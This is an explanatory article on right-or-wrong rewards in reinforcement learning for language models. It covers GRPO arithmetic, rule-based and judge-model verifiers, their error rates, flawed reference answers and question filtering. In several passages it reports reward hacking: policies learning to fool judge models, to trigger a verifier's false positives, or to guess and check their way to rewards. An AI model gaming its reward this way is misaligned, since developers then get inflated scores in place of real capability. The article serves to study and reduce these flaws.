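# Right-or-wrong rewards from judge models in reinforcement learning across mathematics, science, code and tool use

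## How a model learns from right-or-wrong verdicts

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding the actions that turn out well. Developers of large language models use it to improve reasoning. The model attempts a question whose answer is known, a checking procedure decides whether the result is right, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models. In the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network to predict which responses people prefer, then reward the model for responses that this network scores highly.

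The policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a question, and a verifier is whatever assigns the rollout a right-or-wrong verdict. In most cases, the verifier compares the policy's final answer with a stored reference answer.

The reward depends only on the outcome. As Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, every token (a word or piece of a word) before the last one gets no reward, and the finished response gets a single number. A response with faulty reasoning therefore gets 1 if its answer is correct, and a slip in the last line results in 0 even when the reasoning is sound.

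### One question through one training step

Suppose the policy is asked for the probability that two fair dice show an even total. The reference answer is 1/2. The policy attempts the question eight times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. If three attempts end in 1/2 and five end in something else, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s.

A training method has to turn those eight numbers into a change to the policy. The common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an additional network, the value model or critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average reward as the expectation, which saves a good deal of computation. Each rollout gets an advantage:

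A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the rollout's own reward, μ is the mean reward of its group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1, σ equals √(k(G − k)) / G for k correct rollouts out of G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). In the dice example, μ is 3/8, or 0.375, and σ is √15 / 8, about 0.484. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and an incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77.

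The update applies each rollout's advantage to every token in it. Tokens in the three correct rollouts become somewhat more probable in their context, and tokens in the other five become somewhat less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by moving the policy, and the original method also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with new questions. To train R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That makes about 5.3 million verdicts, far more than people could give by hand.

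How strongly a rollout counts depends on how the rest of its group fared:

| Correct out of 8 | μ | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so r − μ is zero for all eight rollouts and the group produces no update. (Software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The rollouts all failed or all succeeded, so the model has no contrast between them to learn from. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that the update equals σ times the contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts. This multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous.

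Unanimous groups, in which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, are common. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 32 are unanimous. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. The GRPO variant DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by σ, so lopsided groups get less weight relative to evenly split ones.

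Some developers have moved away from groups for long agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many turns and some rollouts take far longer than others. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one rollout per question and brings back a value model. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, returned to PPO for such tasks in GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. In the experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), group-based GRPO beat a lightweight reproduction of the single-rollout method on reasoning tasks, which a model answers in a single turn, but lost to it on agentic ones.

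### Three kinds of verifier

GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The arithmetic above has no term for whether an answer is actually correct. Verifiers come in three main kinds.

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference answer. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses this method for mathematics, rewarding an exact match on the final number or expression. For programming problems, it uses an execution-based check, which runs the policy's program in a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage) and gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test.

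The third kind is a judge model, a language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and asked for a YES or a NO. It withheld the policy's reasoning so that it could not bias the verdict. Judges suit answers with many valid wordings. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) applies this principle, using exact matching for answers with one fixed form, trained yes-or-no models for free-form answers in mathematics, logic and science, and a sandbox for code.

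### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong result and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Its precision is the share of accepted results that are right, and its recall is the share of right results that it accepts.

*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can draw olympiad-level ability out of textbooks, has real counts. Its developers ran a rule-based checker on 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and passed every rejection to a judge model for a second verdict. A combination of this sort is a hybrid verifier. Taking the combined verdict as the truth, the rule-based checker did as follows:

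| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 739 | 0 | 739 |
| Checker rejects | 1,753 | 4,228 | 5,981 |
| Total | 2,492 | 4,228 | 6,720 |

The checker's precision is 739 / 739, or 1, and its recall is 739 / 2,492, just under 30%. The developers did not send the answers it accepted to the judge, so the count of zero wrong answers among them is an assumption. If the judge had overturned 39 of them, precision would have been 700 / 739, about 95%. Recall also depends on the judge. If some of the 1,753 answers that the checker rejected and the judge accepted were in fact wrong, the checker missed fewer right answers than the table shows.

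The dice question shows how each kind of checker error changes the advantages in a group. If one of the three correct rollouts gives its answer as 0.5, a crude checker that compares character strings may reject it. Only two rollouts then earn a reward, and the rejected one has an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1.29, so training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. If the checker instead accepts one of the five wrong answers, that rollout's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1.00. A false positive does the most harm in a group where every other rollout fails, because a single accepted rollout out of eight gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible at that group size.

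Rule-based answer checkers tend to produce false negatives, while judge models more often produce false positives, though Gupta and Joshi found exceptions to both tendencies. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, measures how much of the true signal remains. It weights both errors equally, but training may teach a policy to produce answers that trigger a particular false positive, while giving it no incentive to seek false negatives.

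### Why developers began with rules and then added judges

That danger is one reason DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, for reasoning tasks in early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the measured reward climbs while true performance stalls or falls. Retraining them would also have taken more computation and complicated the pipeline. R1-Zero's reward instead came only from rules. One rule checked whether a boxed final answer was correct or a program passed its tests, and another, weighted equally, checked whether the reasoning was between the required tags. Trained this way, R1-Zero improved its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

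DeepSeek's experience applies only partly to judge models. The reward hacking it documented arose with a model that scored answers by human preference, without a reference answer. When the company trained R1 itself, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure could lead to hacking. A judge that compares an answer with a stored one has a much narrower task, but policies have since learned to fool judges of this kind too.

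Researchers turned to judges because rule-based checkers are limited. These checkers restrict training to questions whose answers a program can compare, and even there they can reject much of the correct work, as the StudyBench counts show. DeepSeek met the first limit in the R1 project when it built a supervised dataset of about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added questions that its rules could not grade, and for some of these it gave its DeepSeek-V3 model the reference answer and the model's answer and asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. DeepSeek used these verdicts to filter finished examples, not as rewards in reinforcement learning, so training did not repeatedly reward the policy for finding the judge's weak points.

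According to the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), Tencent used a small judge model to give the 1 or 0 reward during reinforcement learning in mathematics, logic and science, while a sandbox checked code. Its stated aim was to reduce false negatives caused by formatting, units and synonyms. The StudyBench developers drew the opposite conclusion from their own figures, so they offer only the rule-based stage as a training reward, despite its low recall, and use the judge only to score the leaderboard. Which choice is better depends on how many false positives the judge produces and whether the policy can find them, and neither team's account of its verifier is enough to determine this.

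### The GLM-5 recipe

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University described one of the broadest published recipes in their February report, *GLM-5* (2026). The model of the same name went through three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic work and general conversation. The reasoning stage used a modified GRPO with 32 rollouts per question and trained on roughly equal shares of mathematics, science, code and tool-integrated reasoning, in which the policy can call tools before it answers.

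The mathematics and science questions came from open datasets and outside annotation companies. The team kept only questions that the previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved, to remove those that would yield groups in which every attempt succeeds. Stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also had to be able to solve them, which gives some assurance that a solution is within reach. The code questions combined competitive programming with scientific tasks that the team had broken down into small pieces of code. For tool-integrated reasoning, the team reused the harder mathematics and science questions and commissioned new ones that call for tools.

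The report's only sentence on verification states that the team assigned judge models or evaluation systems according to each question's domain and source, and that these returned binary rewards. The post-training chapter does not identify the judges, give their error rates or specify which sources went to a judge and which to a program. The team reports stable and significant gains in all four domains but includes no ablation (a comparison run with one component changed or removed), so readers cannot tell how much the judges contributed or whether simpler rules would have done as well.

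These gaps matter more because GLM-4.7 rarely solved these questions, and an error rate that looks harmless on easy questions can be serious on hard ones. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts are right, a judge that accepts every right answer and only 5% of the wrong ones will accept 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so nearly half of the rewards go to mistakes.

When the team evaluated GLM-5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it also found that scores changed with the judge model and the wording of its instructions, and that open-source judges could introduce systematic bias. For those evaluations it used OpenAI's o3-mini, which agreed best with human annotators in its case studies. The team published no comparable check of the judges that supplied the training reward.

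## Choosing questions and reference answers that can be judged

A verifier's error rate depends partly on the questions. Verifiers work best when a question has one short right answer and the reference answer is correct. Many questions in raw collections fail at least one of these conditions, so developers remove or rewrite them before training.

An invented physics question illustrates each step: "An electron is in the ground state of a one-dimensional infinite well, and the well becomes three times as wide. What is the ratio of the energies: (A) 1/9, (B) 1/3, (C) 3 or (D) 9?" The energy is inversely proportional to the square of the width, so the intended answer is 1/9.

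### Unclear questions, guesses and proofs

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) collected several hundred thousand competition-grade problems, more than 80% in mathematics and the rest in physics and chemistry. It first dropped questions with incomplete statements, inconsistent notation or unclear requirements. The electron question is unclear in this way, because "the ratio of the energies" could mean new to old or old to new. The answer 9 is therefore as defensible as 1/9, and a verifier that has only 1/9 as its reference answer will reject 9 however well it compares expressions.

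With multiple-choice questions, the policy can also guess the right answer without solving the problem. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) put the chance of a correct guess on closed questions at 25% to 50%. If the policy picks one of four options at random, a group of eight rollouts has a 90% chance of containing both right and wrong guesses. GRPO then reinforces the correct guesses, and if only one of the eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65. A better verifier would not help, because the rewarded answers really are correct.

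ByteDance Seed turned its multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones, and altered some mathematics problems so that the answer would be an integer, which is easy to compare. Albalak and colleagues describe the conversion in more detail. They found about 117,000 multiple-choice questions among 643,374 problems and used Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to rewrite them in four steps:

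1. Extract the mathematical concepts and the key details, and plan the rewrite and the form of the answer.
2. Rewrite the question without its options.
3. Judge whether the new version is open-ended, keeps all the original information and makes sense without the options.
4. Verify that the output contains everything the plan called for.

This left 88,983 questions. The team then kept those that at least one of two Llama models could solve, dropped those that the smaller model always solved, and ran its general filters again. The final set had 47,010 questions, about 40% of the multiple-choice questions the team had found. The electron question would become "What is the ratio of the new ground-state energy to the old one? Give a fraction."

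Short answers make guessing harder, but a policy may still try plausible candidates and test each against the conditions of the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for final answers encourage this, since guessing and checking always beats giving up and earns the same reward as a derivation. Its evidence comes from benchmark answers, and no controlled training experiment has yet tested the idea.

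Albalak and colleagues removed true/false and yes/no questions because these don't have a longer answer to recover. They also removed about 40,500 proof questions, because a proof can take many correct forms and they knew of no quick way to check one written in ordinary language. They removed about 88,000 more questions that had several parts, which raise the unsolved problem of partial credit. Tencent also excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the 150,000 samples it used to train the model in the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report*.

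### Finding wrong reference answers

A well-posed question can still have a wrong reference answer. Checking every reference by hand would take too long, so ByteDance Seed had strong reasoning models answer each question several times. The team suspected a reference when the models' answers agreed closely with one another but contradicted it, or when the models needed very few reasoning tokens. Human experts then checked the suspect questions. After cleaning and conversion, the team had 100,000 problems in mathematics and science.

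Suppose the key for the electron question gives 1/3, the result of forgetting to square the width. If fifteen of sixteen attempts give 1/9, the question goes to an expert, who corrects the key. But if the models also forget the square, their answers match the wrong key and nobody checks it. If the question is so hard that their answers scatter, too few agree on another answer to raise suspicion. Wrong reference answers are therefore most likely to survive on hard questions and on those that invite a common mistake.

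### What wrong references do to training

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers among the supposedly incorrect labels used in an earlier study. That study, one of several suggesting that label errors hardly matter, had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect labels came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on correct labels. Its incorrect labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were right. Either the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one, or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

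Zhu and Kang then built a set of labels that really were wrong. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge removed any label that matched one. The researchers inspected 100 of the results, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions and repeated the process. A final sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The procedure removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels and left 12,769 problems.

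Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels gave lower average accuracy than training on correct labels, by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training on entirely wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. It also led to shorter responses, and with several attempts per problem the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

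Human errors had the same effect. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of the 600 examples they sampled from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones.

The harm from a wrong reference answer depends on whether the policy can produce that answer. Suppose the key lists 1/3 for the electron question. If three of eight rollouts omit the square and answer 1/3, each gets an advantage of +1.29, while the rollouts that correctly answer 1/9 get −0.77. If the key instead lists an answer no rollout would give, such as "17 kg", all eight rewards are zero and the question only wastes computation.

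Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases by training a small Qwen model on 800 problems. They replaced correct labels either with strings the model was unlikely to output or with wrong answers taken from its current rollouts. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards it scored as follows:

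| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model is unlikely to produce | Labels from the model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model's own mistakes did more harm at every rate, though the difference was under two points at middle rates. At 90%, these mistakes left the model worse than before training. This is a severe test because the labels came from the current rollouts, so they always matched an answer that training could reinforce, while a fixed error in a real dataset matches one only some of the time.

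Training on such labels can also reinforce their errors. Zhu and Kang's policy received 149% more reward on wrong labels than on correct ones, because it already favoured those answers, and its outputs lost variety faster. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop in training that uses the policy's majority answer as the label. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the labels got worse. Masking the wrong labels kept training stable.

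Random labels can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, a worse result than when the model's own wrong answers served as labels. This is possibly because a policy can match such a number by accident, and a rare match gets a large advantage whatever reasoning led to it. Randomly flipped verdicts, by contrast, mostly slow learning.

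Some models also seem to tolerate wrong labels well. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced references with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, performance stayed close to the clean run with up to 30% of labels wrong, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at up to 70%. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, deteriorated once half the labels were wrong. These results are compatible with Zhu and Kang's small losses at low error rates but conflict with their findings at high rates. Heavy exposure to mathematics before reinforcement learning may protect some models, but that would be a poor reason to leave errors in a dataset meant for several domains.

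Correcting wrong labels has worked better than modifying the training algorithm to compensate for them. Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms with half the labels wrong, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data, including one that was given the true error rate. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that re-verifying labels was the only remedy for wrong references. Yang and colleagues' method is a partial exception. It replaces a label during training when the policy's majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining support. When half the labels came from the model's own mistakes, the method raised the average from 35.5% to 41.9%. When 90% did, it reached only 25.1%, about the same as before training.

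### Filtering by difficulty

Once the references are in order, developers select questions that the policy can learn from. Questions it always or never solves produce no update under GRPO, so Rahman and colleagues kept only those that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. Difficulty filters can also expose bad references, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, designed theirs to do both. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 questions in six domains. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one from the Qwen3 family each attempted every question 16 times. The team discarded a question if any of these held:

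- The weak model succeeded at least 15 times, so the question was too easy.
- The strong model never succeeded, which often points to an ambiguous question, a wrong label or a task unsuited to this kind of training.
- The weak model succeeded more often than the strong one. The team found that this often meant a wrong reference, which the weak model may have memorised from earlier training.

For science, where both the data and the judge model were noisier, it also discarded any question on which the strong model's success rate was less than 0.5 above the weak model's. Here is how the electron question would fare with different results:

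| Weak model, out of 16 | Strong model, out of 16 | Gap in success rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.06 | Discarded as too easy |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Discarded because the strong model never succeeds |
| 9 | 1 | −0.50 | Discarded because the weak model does better |
| 7 | 14 | 0.44 | Discarded by the science rule alone |
| 0 | 6 | 0.38 | Discarded by the science rule alone |
| 5 | 14 | 0.56 | Kept |

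One would expect the third row if the reference answer were 1/3 and the weak model tended to omit the square. But if the strong model made that mistake more often than the weak one, the wrong reference could pass every test.

Guru's science questions came from a web-based collection of 232,000. The team kept only university-level and doctoral questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They also removed multiple-choice and true/false questions, and questions whose answers demanded extreme numerical precision, which left 31,700. The difficulty rules cut these to 3,600, less than 2% of the original collection.

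### What the filters throw away

Some of the discarded questions were sound. A gap of 0.5 is possible only if the strong model succeeds at least half the time, so the science rule excludes every question that this model finds really hard. Sixteen attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A strong model with a 10% chance of solving a question will fail all 16 attempts about 19% of the time, which makes the question look defective. The strong model also scores zero if the judge rejects a correct answer every time because of its wording. Filtering on those scores therefore favours questions that the judge can already grade, which makes training cleaner but gives the policy less practice on the others.

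*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) illustrates how much a success filter can remove. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts at 417 of 903 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Human experts have published solutions to these problems, so the repeated failures reflect the model's limits far more than flaws in the questions. The researchers made a training set of these 417 problems, using the expert solutions to guide a teacher model.

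Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that their success filter probably removed valid problems that were too hard for their models. They limited the loss by not applying the filter to four sources that came with ready-made answers, including two collections of competition problems that their smaller model could hardly solve. This seems a sensible compromise, because a model's failure is useful evidence against a doubtful reference answer but weak evidence against one that people have already checked.

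Training on harder questions can raise some scores and lower others. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7B model on filtered mathematics instead of the full set, its score on AMC competition problems rose by 6.3 points, but its score on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, fell by 9.2 points. The effect of excluding whole question formats is harder to assess. ByteDance Seed reports that reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over to tasks without definite answers, but a policy rewarded only for short final answers is not directly trained to write proofs that others can follow.

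Filtering questions by whether a strong model can answer them correctly also requires a model stronger than the policy. Z.ai had such models when it filtered GLM-5's questions. A developer training the strongest model available has no such model, so for the questions that would teach its model most, it has to rely on reference answers that people or formal methods have verified.

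## Checking mathematical answers with rules and a second opinion

Even when the questions and reference answers are sound, a verifier still has to recognise a correct answer in whatever form the policy writes it. In mathematics, a rule-based checker usually does this, and sometimes a judge model rechecks the answers that the checker rejects.

### From a rollout to a verdict

The checker first has to find the answer, so developers usually tell the policy to put it in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas. The checker then reads only what is in the box. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested a deliberately faulty checker that ignored such markers and took the first number anywhere in the response. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and also tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to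 zero. Ray wrote these wrong answers to expose particular bugs, so the faulty checker would accept a smaller share of wrong answers from real rollouts.

The checker next parses the answer, turning the text into a mathematical expression, and removes differences that carry no meaning, such as spacing or a second LaTeX command for the same fraction. Then it compares the result with the reference answer. One checker that Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited makes up to three comparisons and accepts the answer as soon as one succeeds:

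1. As text, the two must be identical.
2. As numbers, they may differ by at most 0.01% of the reference.
3. As symbolic expressions, they must be equivalent according to SymPy, an algebra library for the Python language. One way to test this is to subtract one from the other and see whether the result simplifies to zero.

A checker built this way, with no special rules for intervals or units, would treat some typical pairs as follows:

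| Reference answer | Rollout's answer | Checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Accepts | The text differs, but the numbers are equal |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | Rejects | The numbers differ by 0.1%, ten times the tolerance |
| 3m/2 − 1 | (3m − 2)/2 | Accepts | The difference simplifies to zero |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Rejects | One is an interval and the other an inequality |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Rejects | Without the units, 3 differs from 180 |
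| 0.5π | 90° | Rejects | Without a conversion, 1.57 differs from 90 |

A programmer can write a rule for each of the last three rows, but some rules introduce new errors. A checker that ignores units will accept "3 hours" for a reference of 3, but also "3 minutes". Converting the degree sign to radians makes 90° equal 0.5π. But if the policy answers only "90", the checker would need the question to determine whether it asked for degrees, and rule-based checkers normally receive only the policy's answer and the reference.

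Software bugs cause further errors. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared five available checkers before training their models. One dropped the exponent when it parsed a boxed a², and another sometimes stalled. Two more had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives than Math-Verify, the open-source Hugging Face library they chose. Their reward function parses the rollout's answer, compares it with the reference answer as text and, if that fails, calls Math-Verify's equivalence test. They also had to put the reference answer in a box before parsing it, because parsing it without the box could change the expression.

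### Small changes that flip a verdict

Xin measured how much such details matter by testing checkers on answers whose correctness was certain. The audit took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that keep the meaning, for example by adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Every rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative by construction, so no person or stronger model has to settle it. Across four checker configurations, the results were:

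| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites given any verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath family | 95.2% | 100% | Spacing and punctuation (50%) |
| Three-step checker described above | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Spacing and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Spacing and punctuation (74%) |

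Both Math-Verify configurations accepted a LaTeX fraction for 1/2 but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed. They disagreed with each other on half of the rewrites. The three-step checker crashed on or failed to parse 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted the rest. In training, a missing verdict would usually mean a reward of 0, just like a rejection.

The text normaliser's acceptance rate in the first row is as high as it is only because Xin scored each checker on just the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. For the normaliser, that excludes sets and unreduced fractions. It rejected all 2,696 rewrites of those kinds, and counting them would lower the rate to about 87%.

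These percentages also don't predict error rates in training, because the kinds of rewrite don't occur equally often in real rollouts. Some failures may depend on how the calling program passes text to the library, as the boxing problem in the Skywork project suggests. A developer could fix many of these failures easily by stripping spaces and final punctuation before the comparison.

Xin also found a false positive that depends only on the size of the answer. The three-step checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because a difference of one then falls within the 0.01% tolerance. For example, if the correct answer to a counting problem is 12,870, a rollout that omits the empty case and answers 12,869 would earn the full reward. The other three configurations rejected all off-by-one answers.

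Math-Verify has a different weakness. In Ray's tests, it accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer. A stricter SymPy-based checker rejected them, but it could parse only 76% of the test cases, while Math-Verify could parse 90%.

### How many right answers the rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 8,000 labelled examples to estimate error rates on real model output. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets, generated answers with models of different strengths, and had GPT-4o label each answer as right or wrong. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

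They then tested three rule-based checkers on the answers from their strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 99% or higher on every dataset. Recall varied much more:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

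Huang and colleagues emphasise an average recall of 86% and a low of 78%, but both figures are for the VERL checker, which mostly compares text and can't parse LaTeX into expressions. Better software reduces the average share of correct answers marked wrong from 14% to 7%, though all three checkers did worst on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging of the four sets. On general science questions, their recall was only 35% to 58%.

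Math-Verify also rejected a larger share of correct answers from models trained to reason at length than from weaker models, apparently because only the stronger models solve the questions whose answers are complicated to write. This comparison is between different models, so it suggests but does not prove that this share would grow as a single policy improves during training.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many rejected answers were correct. They collected 226,000 answers to Big-Math questions that the PRIME checker, another widely used set of rules, had marked wrong. Two judge models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

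That 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it can't be compared directly with recall. On StudyBench, the rule-based checker rejected about 70% of the correct answers, yet only 29% of the answers it rejected were correct, because the policy also gave thousands of wrong answers.

The most common cause in Xu and colleagues' sample was ordinary language in the reference or the model's answer. In one case, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting was the next most common, followed by differences in notation, such as intervals versus inequalities. Some cases are matters of judgement. Their catalogue counts 1.3% as equivalent to a reference of 1.27%, but 1.3% would be wrong if the question asked for two decimal places.

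False negatives reduce the usable training data as well as accuracy. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the PRIME checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, while the judge models found none for only 35%. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had produced at least one right answer, but all eight rewards were 0, so GRPO made no update. Such errors tend to affect a question's whole group of rollouts together. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures among eight rollouts for the same question, but caution that question difficulty may explain part of it.

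### A judge for the rejected answers

An answer that passes the rules is almost certainly right, so a hybrid verifier sends only the rejected answers to its judge model. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer for an angle was π/4 and the rollout gave 45°. The rules rejected it, but a small DeepSeek model converted between radians and degrees and accepted it.

An invented case shows the trade. Suppose the policy produces 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. The rules accept 860 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, leaving 140 right and 995 wrong answers for the judge. If the judge has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 3%, it accepts 84 of the right ones and about 30 of the wrong ones:

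| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 860 | 5 | 86.0% | 99.4% |
| Added by the judge | 84 | 30 | | |
| Hybrid verifier | 944 | 35 | 94.4% | 96.4% |

The hybrid scores better on the measure J, at 0.91 against 0.86. However, about a quarter of the answers the judge adds are wrong, a much higher share than in the total.

The hybrid loses more precision on hard questions, such as those Z.ai selected for GLM-5. If only 100 of the 2,000 answers were right, precision would be 90% with the rules alone and 59% with the hybrid, although J would not change.

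Huang and colleagues' measurements follow the same pattern. They combined Math-Verify with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a judge:

| Verifier | DeepScaleR precision | DeepScaleR recall | Skywork-OR1 precision | Skywork-OR1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Judge alone | 97.9% | 77.4% | 94.8% | 72.1% |
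| Hybrid | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 90.3% |

On DeepScaleR, the hybrid raises recall by 3.3 points and lowers precision by 0.9 points. On the harder Skywork-OR1, it lowers precision by more than it raises recall. The judge does badly alone because small reasoning models can overthink simple comparisons. In the hybrid, the rules settle those comparisons before the judge is used.

A hybrid verifier can't correct the rules' own false positives. If the checker accepts 12,869 for 12,870, the judge never reads the answer.

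### What the second opinion buys in training

Huang and colleagues used this hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, with GRPO and eight rollouts per question, and compared it with training on Math-Verify's rules alone. The model averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0% after training with rules alone, and 57.3% after training with the hybrid, which took 25.7% longer. Training longer with rules alone did not make up the difference. Most of the gain came from harder tests. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy was 20.4% with the hybrid and 15.3% with rules alone, while on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the two runs scored within a point of each other.

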